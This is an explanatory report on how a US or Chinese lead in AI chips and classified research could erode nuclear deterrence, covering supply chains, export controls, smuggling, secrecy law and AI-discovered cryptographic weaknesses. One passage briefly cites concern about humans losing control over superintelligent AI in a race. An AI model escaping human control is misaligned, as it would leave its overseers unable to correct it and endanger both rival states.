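# Symmetry breaking in AI development: how one state's lead could undermine deterrence

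## What keeps two AI powers in balance, and what would break it?

Symmetry breaking in AI development occurs when two rival states can each match what the other builds, and then one gains a lead the other cannot match. The term comes from physics. A pencil balanced on its point falls in one direction, even though the laws governing it favour none. Similarly, two states can face the same technology and incentives, and a small difference, such as a better chip, can still leave one far ahead. The main real-world case is the United States and China, which are home to the leading AI developers and both have nuclear weapons.

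Strategists write less often of "symmetry breaking" than of a capability gap, as Pimpale does in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), or of a decisive strategic advantage. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, define the latter as a state's ability to get the outcomes it prefers across every lever of power and to hold that position indefinitely. A state whose AI is two years better than anyone else's has a capability gap, but it has a decisive strategic advantage only if no rival can still hurt it badly enough to refuse its terms. Patell and Guest doubt that any state could achieve this, because it would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation below a disastrous level. For nuclear-armed rivals, then, balance depends on whether each can keep up in AI and, if it cannot, whether it can still retaliate.

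### The nuclear layer

Deterrence means preventing an attack by convincing the attacker that it would lose more than it gained. McCallion (2025), in *Grand Strategy*, says a defender can do this by persuading the attacker either that the attack will fail or that the punishment will outweigh the gains. The attacker must believe that the defender has the means and the will to follow through. It must also believe that holding back will spare it, since it has no reason to hold back if it will be punished anyway. In the war in Ukraine, for example, Russia put its nuclear forces on a special alert early on, which many observers read as a warning to NATO, according to the *Introduction* to a 2026 roundtable on emerging technologies in the *Texas National Security Review*. NATO members sent Ukraine weapons and intelligence but kept their own armies out.

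The threat of nuclear retaliation deters another nuclear power only if the forces behind it can survive a first strike. The ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still answer with a devastating one is called second-strike capability, and missile submarines are the standard example of a force that provides it. The US Navy had 14 of them in 2025, each with 20 launch tubes for long-range missiles. Their basic mission is to stay hidden at sea, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Navy Columbia (SSBN-826) Class Ballistic Missile Submarine Program* (2025). An enemy that cannot find them cannot carry out a disarming first strike, which is an attack that destroys or disables all of a rival's nuclear forces before the rival can use them. When both sides have forces like these, each can destroy the other even after suffering a surprise attack, a condition strategists call mutually assured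 destruction.

The nuclear balance took time to develop. The United States alone had the bomb from 1945 until the Soviet Union produced its own in 1949, and it kept a lead in numbers and quality for years afterwards. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) recounts that the United States first tried to lock in its lead by enlarging its stockpile. From the early 1960s, much of the gap disappeared, and American policy moved towards mutual deterrence and then treaties. The best-known precedent for a technological monopoly between great powers therefore lasted four years, despite American efforts to stay ahead.

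A balance also depends on arms-race stability, in which neither side gains enough from building more weapons to set off an open-ended build-up. Washington and Moscow sought this in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited interceptors because each new one on one side would have given the other a reason to build more missiles to get through. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* (Gavin, 2026) traces the thinking behind the treaty to the economist Thomas Schelling and his circle, who held that two nuclear rivals are safer when both remain vulnerable.

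Crisis stability is a condition in which neither side gains by striking first during a confrontation. Schelling worried that the fear of being struck first gives a state a reason to strike first. A state can wait if it trusts its submarines to survive an attack and retaliate. Soviet planners in the 1960s did not feel they could wait. Acton (2013), in *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*, notes that their war plans relied entirely on striking before an American attack arrived, partly because they believed the Americans were planning the same.

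Acton sees arms-race and crisis instability as one phenomenon that unfolds over different timescales. A state that fears for its arsenal can fire within minutes, raise its alert level within hours, move existing missiles within months, or build new ones over years. In early 1962 the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, learned that American officials had examined a first-strike plan the previous summer, and the news helped push him towards putting missiles in Cuba. An AI lead would probably take months or years to mature, so a worried rival would have time to try several of these responses.

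Deterrence does not require equal arsenals. McCallion points out that under mutually assured destruction, the balance of power matters considerably less for a state's security because the weaker side can still annihilate its attacker. Acton reports that many Chinese writers instead treat balance and symmetry as part of what strategic stability means, and doubt that the classic theory applies directly to a relationship as unequal as China's with the United States. On McCallion's view, deterrence would hold even if one state pulled far ahead in AI, as long as the other's second strike survived, whereas the Chinese view implies that a wide gap is a problem even before it threatens the weaker state's nuclear weapons.

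### What goes into AI capability

AI capability comes from compute, algorithms, data and people. Compute is the computing power available to build and run AI systems, and it depends on the number and quality of chips. Developers train a model by running a vast number of calculations over a large body of data, and their algorithms determine how much the model learns from each calculation. People invent the algorithms, increasingly with help from AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes AI coding agents as already crucial to AI engineering.

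Algorithmic efficiency is the amount of capability that a given amount of compute yields. Multiplying the two gives a rough measure of a state's total means for AI development:

effective compute = compute × algorithmic efficiency

Suppose a new training method lets a developer reach the same test scores with a third of the computation. Efficiency has tripled, and so has effective compute, even though the developer has no more chips. Researchers measure progress in much this way. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), for instance, looks for later models that match the capability of earlier ones with less training compute. The formula has no separate terms for data and people. Better data mostly counts as higher efficiency, and better researchers make efficiency rise faster.

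Algorithmic efficiency has risen fast. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites a 2024 estimate of about threefold a year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) starts from another estimate, that over a decade compute grew about ten-million-fold and efficiency more than ten-thousand-fold. The two estimates are roughly consistent, since tripling every year for ten years gives a factor of about 59,000. The decade estimate implies that compute grew about fivefold a year and that effective compute, the product of compute and efficiency, grew at least a hundred-billion-fold over the decade.

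The two factors in the formula are not independent. *Origin* tested individual innovations and found that most gave small gains that were the same at any scale. Together these gains came to less than a tenfold improvement, roughly a tenth of the total at 2023 levels of compute. Other innovations give larger gains as compute grows. A state with more chips may therefore get more out of the same published idea than a rival with fewer, so a lead in hardware can become a lead in efficiency even without secrecy.

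### Two states and five claims

Two imaginary states, A and B, both have nuclear weapons and submarines to carry them. Each starts with 100 units of compute and an algorithmic efficiency of 1. Their researchers publish their findings, so both states can soon use a good method. Then A develops chips twice as good as B's and replaces its old ones. A now has 200 units of effective compute, while B still has 100.

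If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, doubling computing power is equivalent to about seven and a half months of algorithmic progress. B would need that long to reach A's current level on its old chips, though A will have advanced further by then. While both states share their methods and gain equally from them, A's advantage stays at two to one. If A stops publishing and its methods become three times as efficient as B's, its advantage grows to six to one, because the leads in chips and methods multiply.

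Whether this causes deterrence to fail depends on a chain of five claims. Throughout, state A is the leader and state B is the laggard.

1. A hardware advance opens a gap that B cannot quickly close by buying, copying or building chips of its own.
2. A classifies the software research it does on the new hardware, and the secrets hold well enough to keep the gap open.
3. The gap grows.
4. It becomes large enough to weaken B's nuclear deterrent.
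5. B sees this coming and reacts.

Aarne and Petrie (2025) argue in *Part III* of their study of chips with built-in verification that an early lead in AI lets a state develop still better AI sooner, and that laggards may find it practically impossible to catch up while that growth continues. Secrecy has a poorer record as a way to keep a lead. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews work on the Manhattan Project, the wartime American atomic bomb programme, which Soviet spies penetrated despite strict security. If the leading state's AI methods leak in the same way, its rival regains much of what classification was supposed to deny it.

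Pimpale argues that AI could automate so much engineering that a leader could afford the satellites, interceptors and other forces needed to defeat a rival's arsenal. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) are unsure whether AI would undermine deterrence. Warheads are simple devices by modern standards, and the American arsenal is spread across land, bombers and submarines. Its weapons are not on a network, so no one can hack them directly. Goldstein and Salib conclude that if advanced AI leaves nuclear deterrence intact, the winner of the AI race will not rule the world.

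The first four claims must all hold for A to threaten B's deterrent by this route, but B's reaction depends on what its leaders believe. Patell and Guest argue that the risk of extreme preventive action may rise if foreign governments perceive American AI development as a severe enough threat, even if a decisive advantage is technically impossible. B might attack over a gap that was about to close. Its other options include building more missiles, negotiating a treaty and sabotaging A's AI projects. One proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, would make the threat of sabotage a standing deterrent against any bid for dominance.

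### Why an even race is dangerous too

If the chain fails at the start and A and B stay level, they are still not safe. Military preparations that one state regards as defensive can look like preparations for attack to an equally cautious rival, whose response then seems to confirm the first state's fears. International relations scholars call this the security dilemma. McCallion notes that the American and Soviet arsenals grew to a combined total of nearly 70,000 warheads despite several arms control agreements.

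Mutual vulnerability also did not stop governments from considering how to exploit the risk of war. Gavin recounts that during the Berlin crisis of 1961, Schelling advised President Kennedy to plan for a "war of nerve", in which the United States might use a few nuclear weapons to frighten Moscow into backing down. Yet Schelling's ideas about stability later shaped the missile-defence treaty.

Machines and tired people can also fail even when the balance is stable. The roundtable's *Introduction* retells an incident from the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, when a bear at the perimeter of a military base near Duluth, Minnesota, set off intruder alerts across the region. At an airfield in Wisconsin, the alarm for the start of a war sounded instead. An officer recognised the mistake before nuclear-armed interceptors took off.

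AI makes an even balance harder to keep for at least two reasons. Hatz reports that scholars tend to reject the label "arms race" for AI competition as a whole because AI is a general-purpose technology with uses across the economy. Those uses give A and B commercial reasons to build more even when neither is afraid, so arms-race stability may be harder to reach than it was with missiles. AI is also difficult to count. Rendall and colleagues warn that two governments can disagree about who is stronger and might go to war, each expecting to win.

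Their gravest concern is the loss of human control over superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. This would endanger both states, and a race increases the danger by giving each a reason to cut corners on safety. A close race may be the most dangerous kind, because a month's delay can lose a state its place. Hatz describes a 2022 model by Stafford and colleagues in which closely matched competitors pose a particular danger, and spending on safety can raise the risk by encouraging developers to deploy less mature systems sooner.

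## How could better hardware put one state ahead?

State A's lead would begin with a hardware advance that state B cannot quickly buy, copy or build. Whether state A can get one depends on how companies make AI chips and who controls each stage of production.

### From design to power supply

An AI chip is a package of several pieces of silicon. The logic die does the calculations. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit beside it and supply data fast enough to keep it busy, and a base layer of very fine copper wiring, called the interposer, connects the two. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, has compared how well Huawei and Nvidia, the leading Chinese and American AI chip designers, can get these packages made.

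Chip design is the hardest step for outsiders to block. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts Nvidia's share of the world's AI compute at over 60%, with Google and Amazon supplying much of the rest. But Huawei, Alibaba, Baidu and several smaller Chinese firms also design AI chips, and their main difficulty is finding a factory that can make the chips well.

That factory needs lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns onto silicon wafers. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, whose short wavelength prints finer patterns, and only the Dutch company ASML sells them. Export controls keep them out of China. Chinese factories use an older generation of machines and print a single layer in several passes to get finer detail, which is slower, costs more and leaves more room for error. Epoch thinks China probably won't have its own advanced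 machines until after 2030.

Fabrication turns the wafers into working dies. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the chips inside AI data centres. The TSMC process behind Nvidia's new Rubin chip fits about 224 million transistors into a square millimetre. SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, fits 113 million with its best process in mass production. Epoch expects both companies to improve, with TSMC keeping its two-to-one advantage through 2030.

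Memory is China's tightest bottleneck in 2026. A teardown of Huawei's best chip of 2025 found high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix, and logic dies from TSMC. Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks before American controls took effect in December 2024, and Epoch expects them to use up that stockpile in 2026. Huawei has designed one version of its newest chip, the Ascend 950, around slower memory that Chinese suppliers can provide.

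Packaging joins the pieces of a chip together. Nearly all advanced AI chips are packaged in Taiwan, according to 何 (2026) in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. Huawei's plans for the next two years depend heavily on Chinese packaging firms. Huawei wants its 2028 chip to perform four times as well as its 2026 chip, but Epoch expects transistor density to rise by only about 20%. Most of the gain therefore has to come from larger dies and from more dies in each package, which give the package more ways to fail.

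The last step is electricity, where China, the laggard, may be better placed, partly because export controls cannot reduce its supply. ARI's *The Weakest Link* estimates that American data centres used 184 to 231 terawatt-hours in 2024 and Chinese ones 140. But CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, warned that permits and regulation could limit how much power the United States can supply to new data centres and chip factories.

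A state that wants to shut out a rival therefore has to do it at lithography, advanced fabrication or memory, and the United States dominates none of these alone. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, divide the AI supply chain into 14 layers and 137 elements and conclude that any single country would struggle to cover them all. They add that a government does not necessarily control a company that has its headquarters or a factory on its territory. At this link, "state A" is actually an alliance of the United States, the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and others, and the blockade holds only while its members agree. China can also apply pressure, since it controls some critical points in the chain, according to JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026).

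### Why hardware is slower to copy than software

A spy who steals a chip design still needs a factory able to make the chip, whereas a stolen copy of a finished AI model can run the same day on any suitable computers. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, warns that theft of models and methods could give China much of the American lead overnight.

Running that factory takes tacit skill, which engineers gain by practice and cannot fully write down. Much of it goes into raising the yield, the share of dies that work. Defects fall fairly evenly across a wafer, so a large die is far more likely to contain one than a small die. Huawei's 2025 chip had two logic dies of about 665 square millimetres each, and TSMC reportedly made many of them. For the Ascend 950, which relies much more on SMIC, Huawei shrank the dies to about 400 square millimetres each. Epoch thinks this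 was probably because SMIC's yield is poorer.

Building capacity also takes years, even for a company with money and government support. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, devoted about 5,000 wafers a month to HBM at the end of 2025. The research firm SemiAnalysis expects it to reach 100,000 a month by the end of 2028, and Epoch allows about five more months for a wafer to become part of a finished chip.

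After a new chip is built, immature software delays its use. Nvidia's programming tools, called CUDA, have improved through years of use by the leading AI companies, while Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the Chinese equivalents as buggy, unstable and poorly documented. The Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei chips, but could not complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia.

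### More chips, better chips, or a new kind of chip

A lead in the number of chips comes from money, factories and electricity. B can narrow it by spending more or by smuggling chips, but catching up is expensive. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* reports that Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while the four main American cloud companies plan to spend $650 billion in one year. Chinese developers would probably have less compute than American ones even if Washington lifted all export controls.

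If A's chips are better, B can make up some of the difference by connecting more of its own chips together. Nvidia's standard system links 72 chips, each of which can exchange data with any other at full speed. Huawei plans to ship systems of up to 8,192 chips in late 2026. At that size, Huawei cannot give every pair of chips a full-speed connection, so programmers have to keep the heaviest traffic between neighbouring chips. Larger systems also use more power and break down more often. Epoch regards networking as the area where Huawei competes best, but finds too little evidence from real workloads to conclude that this fully makes up for its weaker chips.

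A new kind of chip could be the hardest lead for B to match, because B's factories and programming tools might be of little use for making a copy. The candidate closest to use is stacked logic, which places layers of transistor circuits on top of one another. Nvidia reportedly plans to introduce it in 2028 with its Feynman chips, made on a far finer TSMC process than Huawei's. Huawei calls its version LogicFolding and plans its first AI chip of this kind for 2030. Two layers would give Feynman the equivalent of more than 500 million transistors per square millimetre, against 137 million for Huawei's chips at that time, so Nvidia's density advantage would grow from about twofold to nearly fourfold. Stacking would therefore extend Nvidia's existing lead, but Huawei is only about two years behind in adopting it.

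Other designs depart further from today's chips. Photonic processors calculate with light, analogue chips use continuously varying signals instead of ones and zeros, and neuromorphic chips imitate networks of neurons. Huawei's systems already use light to carry data between chips, but digital transistors still do the calculating. Epoch attributes the gains it expects from both companies up to 2030 to denser transistors, bigger packages, stacking, faster memory, better networks and better software, so a sudden lead from one of these designs remains speculative. A state that built such a chip would also have to write new software for it, which would give its rival some time.

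### How much a delay costs

Suppose states A and B each hold 10 units of compute and add 10 a year. A then introduces a chip that lets it add 50 a year. The table compares the outcome if B never gets the chip with the outcome if B copies it after one year.

| End of year | A | B, no copy | A ÷ B | B, copy after one year | A ÷ B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| 1 | 60 | 20 | 3 | 20 | 3 |
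| 2 | 110 | 30 | 3.7 | 70 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 160 | 40 | 4 | 120 | 1.3 |

If B never copies the chip, A has four times as much compute as B after three years, and the ratio keeps rising towards five, the ratio of their yearly additions. If B copies it after one year, the ratio peaks at three and then falls towards one, because A stays 40 units ahead while both totals grow. If B copies it after two years, A has 160 units and B has 80 at the end of the third year.

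In practice, additions of compute grow over time, which puts a delayed state further behind. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* found that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If both states' additions grew at that rate and B stayed one year behind, A would keep about 2.5 times B's compute for as long as the growth lasted. With B three years behind, the ratio would be about 16. Even if B copied every chip A added, it would not catch up unless it also shortened the delay.

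### Who has the compute in 2026

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the United States had about 75% of the total performance of the AI supercomputers in its dataset, and China 15%. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which uses customs records, estimated in October 2026 that 72% of the AI compute acquired since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. The two counts use different methods, so China's share may not have fallen by a third. The United States took a larger share, 78%, of the compute acquired in the first half of 2026, as 何 reported. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, but its chips are weaker on average.

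Other measures give somewhat different results. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China's share at around 11%, measured by electrical power, and assumes it will rise to about 15% by 2031. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* found that Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. Parrack uses a ratio of nine to one between the two countries, and Dan Wang, writing in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, uses roughly seven to one.

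National compute totals overstate the advantage of any single American developer, because several rival companies each hold part of the American total. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart. If China pooled its chips in one project and the United States did not, the gap between the two countries' largest projects would be smaller than the gap between their national totals.

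China lags the United States much more in making AI chips than in having them. Epoch estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. In performance, those are equivalent to 880,000 and 23 million units of Nvidia's H100, which first shipped in 2022. By this measure, Huawei's output is less than 4% of Nvidia's, and at most 6% within Epoch's uncertainty range. At the growth rate You found, that gap amounts to about three and a half years. The comparison leaves out other chipmakers in both countries.

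The most powerful Huawei chip of 2026 delivers about half the arithmetic performance of an H100 at one common level of precision. Nvidia's current B300 is nearly seven times as fast as Huawei's chip at a lower precision, and Epoch expects the gap to reach about 17.5 times in 2027. Per dollar, the gap is only about 3.4 times if Huawei's chip costs $20,000, as Epoch assumes. For work limited by memory speed, such as producing a model's answers word by word, the two may offer equal value for money.

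Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a large Chinese data centre in Inner Mongolia that cost $6.4 billion and has the computing power of about 81,000 H100s. That is 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

### Export controls and the ways around them

The United States both loosened and tightened its chip export controls during 2026. In January, the Commerce Department began reviewing case by case whether Nvidia could sell China its H200, an older but still powerful chip. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), from the think tank Institute for Progress, estimated that the new rule could allow exports of up to one million chips. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, calculated that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

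On 19 November the department issued a rule that treats remote access to powerful AI chips as an export. Chinese companies that could not legally buy the best chips had been renting time on them in foreign data centres, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* describes. Companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or cut off access, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). The rule also requires licences for chip sales to five more countries, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* reports that most of these countries are in Southeast Asia and that the rule makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign factories.

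Smuggling has been large enough to affect national compute totals. Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China through 2025, about a third of the country's compute. The estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Using a different method, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) of SemiAnalysis similarly conclude in *No Red Flags* that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. The Horinger site has 170 megawatts for its computers.

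Mismatched trade statistics are part of the evidence that AI chips are being smuggled to China. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, according to Juniewicz in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. Such mismatches can have innocent causes, and the same trade category includes ordinary servers that anyone may sell to China. But according to Nanos and colleagues, the machines passing through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, a price that only AI servers reach. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of diversion. On 3 December 2026, he told a Senate committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", according to *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026).

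### Do controls widen the gap or speed up self-reliance?

According to Rhodium Group, Anthropic and many security hawks argue that the United States has limited time to use its compute lead, and that delay in tightening controls would hand that lead to China. Huang and others reply that tighter controls push China to build its own industry sooner and waste a chance to keep it dependent on American technology.

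Supporters of export controls can point to the bottlenecks in Chinese chipmaking. IFP argues that Huawei cannot make AI chips at scale because the United States and its allies restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. It also argues that Beijing will create demand for Chinese chips whatever Washington does, for instance by keeping American ones out of critical infrastructure, so American sales would do little to hold Huawei back. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) finds that controls have slowed China substantially but are not an absolute barrier, and that American officials repeatedly acted too late.

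The opposing case is strongest on software. Chinese developers who cannot get Nvidia chips have to use Huawei's, and the faults they find help Huawei improve its tools and next designs. Epoch thinks this could become a self-reinforcing cycle, though it has barely begun and Chinese laboratories still choose Nvidia when they can. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and are starting to train them. The food-delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that claim is plausible.

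Rhodium Group's scenarios quantify the disagreement. In one, Washington lets Chinese firms rent compute through the large American cloud companies. In the other, it enforces strict controls on renting, smuggling and H200 sales. The table shows the American advantage in 2030 in each scenario, as a multiple of the compute available to China.

| American policy | Chinese chip production grows slowly | Chinese chip production grows fast |
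|---|---|---|
| Renting allowed | 5 | 3 |
| Strict controls | 17 | 5 |

If China's production grows at the same pace under either policy, as IFP's argument implies, strict controls leave the United States further ahead. If Huang is right that strict controls are what make Chinese production grow fast, the American advantage is five under both policies. By choosing strict controls, Washington would then give up sales and influence, while its relative compute would be no better or worse.

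These figures stop at 2030, when self-reliance might only be starting to produce results. Epoch calculates that even if China's memory production grows 18-fold between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030, Huawei's output in 2030 would be 12% to 18% of Nvidia's in 2028. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, in *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, sees a serious chance that China overtakes the United States after 2030 if it masters EUV lithography while American data centres run short of power.

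## Would classified software research stop rivals from catching up?

A better chip gives state A a lead in compute, and A then has to decide whether to classify the software methods its researchers develop with that compute. If the researchers publish, A keeps only its hardware advantage. If A classifies the research, only people it has vetted may see the methods, and revealing them is a crime. Its rival, state B, then has to get the methods another way, and A's gain from classification depends on how long that takes.

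### How a method reaches a rival

Rivals can catch up most quickly by reading published research. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and any laboratory in the world could then build one. Classification prevents this. Companies had already begun to withhold research for their own reasons. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it did not disclose the model's size, training data or training method.

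Researchers also take methods with them when they change jobs. California law voids most noncompete agreements, so staff move easily between the American laboratories. If the research were classified, a researcher who took a secret to a new employer could go to prison, and security vetting would keep most foreign nationals from working on it.

Guarded buildings, isolated networks and background checks make classified research harder to steal, but a vetted employee can still spy. AI companies have had much weaker protection. In 2024 American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with stealing confidential files on the company's AI computing systems while working with Chinese firms, and a jury convicted Ding in January 2026. *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of the 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, predicted that without better security, China would in effect get its leading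 AI research from laboratories in San Francisco and London.

A rival can also learn from the finished product. In a technique called distillation, a developer sends a strong model many questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. This gives B part of the result without revealing A's method. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek doing this with OpenAI's models. Classifying the research doesn't prevent distillation while A still sells access to the model. A can close suspicious accounts or hide the model's reasoning, but the only sure remedy is to stop selling access, which costs it revenue.

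No law in A can stop researchers in B from having the same idea. Laird (2026), in *AI and International Security*, summarises a paper by an OpenAI team that separates "social secrets", such as plans and decisions, from "technological secrets", such as algorithms and physical principles. Anyone clever enough, and perhaps a capable AI system, can discover technological secrets. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, but did not publish its training recipe. Four months later, in January 2025, DeepSeek published a comparable model and its recipe. OpenAI had disclosed the general approach, and a rival that knows an approach works has much less searching to do.

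### What American law can keep secret

American presidents usually classify information under an executive order, which covers information that the government owns, controls or pays someone to produce. A laboratory that signs a classified contract accepts vetted staff, approved buildings and limits on disclosure for the work under that contract, but those rules don't apply to its other research. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI each won a Defense Department contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025, but they had developed their main training methods with private money.

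The U.S. government can use the patent system to keep some private inventions secret. Under the U.S. Code's *Secrecy of certain inventions and withholding of patent*, a defence agency that thinks an invention would harm national security can have the Commissioner of Patents withhold the patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret. An order lasts up to a year, and the agency can renew it indefinitely. The inventor may appeal to the Secretary of Commerce and claim compensation.

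Agencies are using this power more often. They imposed 356 new orders in the 2024 fiscal year, up from 125 the year before, and 6,471 were in force at the end of the year, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*. Most orders cover inventions developed with government sponsorship, the Federation explained when it published the 2016 figures. Only 49 orders that year applied to inventors who had worked without government support.

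Secrecy orders are a poor way to keep AI methods secret because they depend on a patent application. A company that keeps a training method as a trade secret never files an application, so no agency reviews the method. A researcher who posts a method online without applying for a patent has released it before anyone could issue an order.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 is much stricter. Zhang and Henderson explain in *AI “Born Secret”?* that the Act makes some information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produces it, even a student working from public sources. The government has occasionally applied the rule to private work. According to the Federation of American Scientists, a former head of classification at the Department of Energy recalled that the rule covered some laser fusion technology that the company KMS Fusion developed in the early 1970s.

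The Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* defines "restricted data" as information about atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material, and the use of that material to produce energy. Zhang and Henderson argue that an AI model that gives out bomb designs could break the law, and that the definition might even cover the weights of an openly released model, the numbers that store what it has learned. The definition would not cover a more efficient way to train language models, so Congress would have to pass a new law to make such methods classified from the moment they are created.

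The rule has also been hard to enforce when people work out secrets on their own. In 1979 the government sued the magazine *The Progressive* over an article explaining how a hydrogen bomb works, which its writer had pieced together from interviews and public sources. A judge blocked publication, but the government dropped the case months later, after others had printed similar material.

### The cryptography findings of 2026

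In cryptography, private AI research went from open to secret within a few months. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), publicly available in July of that year, described two attacks that the company's researchers had found with an AI model. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The other worked against a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected systems in use.

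More serious findings stayed private. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) traces the affair to talks that began in the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the National Security Agency (NSA), the main American code-breaking agency, that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics that could unlock encryption. They had not broken it, but they thought they plausibly could with enough compute. Some intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work.

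On 2 December the NSA and two other government bodies announced that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. They added that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*).

Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. The companies had promptly told the government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They withheld the names of the algorithms, their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They also restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. The weaknesses do not affect the newer American standards for encryption that can withstand quantum computers, and both companies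 plan to move their systems to those standards by mid-2027.

According to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report based on two anonymous sources, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had already paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. The agency was considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive work and give it a first look at significant results. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. According to Barrett's *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (2026), the NSA on 8 December disputed reports that it had asked for a pause.

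If the reports of a pause are right, the government got much of this secrecy by asking companies for it. VandeHei also says that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. The companies' cooperation makes up for gaps in the law, at least while they share the government's concern.

The secret held for months, but outsiders began working it out as soon as officials gave advice. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) describes how the programmer Filippo Valsorda studied which algorithms the NSA singled out in its guidance. He inferred that the hidden discovery might be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves, a widely used family of codes, and that it might work on ordinary computers. The security expert Bruce Schneier heard from a source that one of these curves was broken. Nobody has confirmed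 either account, but a foreign intelligence service could read the same guidance and know where to look.

The two companies' separate discoveries are also evidence that a third laboratory could make a similar one. Soghoian told Reuters, "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." Anthropic and OpenAI noted in their statement that laboratories outside the United States are also doing research.

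### How long past secrets lasted

Britain's code-breaking agency, GCHQ, once held such a monopoly on public-key cryptography, which lets people exchange secret messages without first sharing a key. Outsiders matched its working methods within two to four years. James Ellis of GCHQ showed in 1970 that the idea was possible, and his colleagues Clifford Cocks and Malcolm Williamson found working methods in 1973 and 1974. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, working in the open, published the equivalent of Williamson's method in 1976, and three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found the equivalent of Cocks's in 1977. GCHQ kept its work secret until 1997, when public-key cryptography was already protecting shopping on the internet.

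Differential cryptanalysis stayed secret for much longer. It is a way of attacking a cipher by making small changes to the input and studying how the encrypted output changes. IBM researchers had found it by 1974, while designing the cipher that became the American Data Encryption Standard. The NSA already knew of it and wanted it kept secret, so IBM strengthened the cipher without explaining why. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir rediscovered the technique and published it in 1990, and an IBM designer confirmed the earlier discovery in 1994. The secret lasted about 16 years, at a time when few people outside governments and large companies studied ciphers. Thousands of researchers in the United States and China now work on similar problems in AI, so AI secrets are likely to last for less time.

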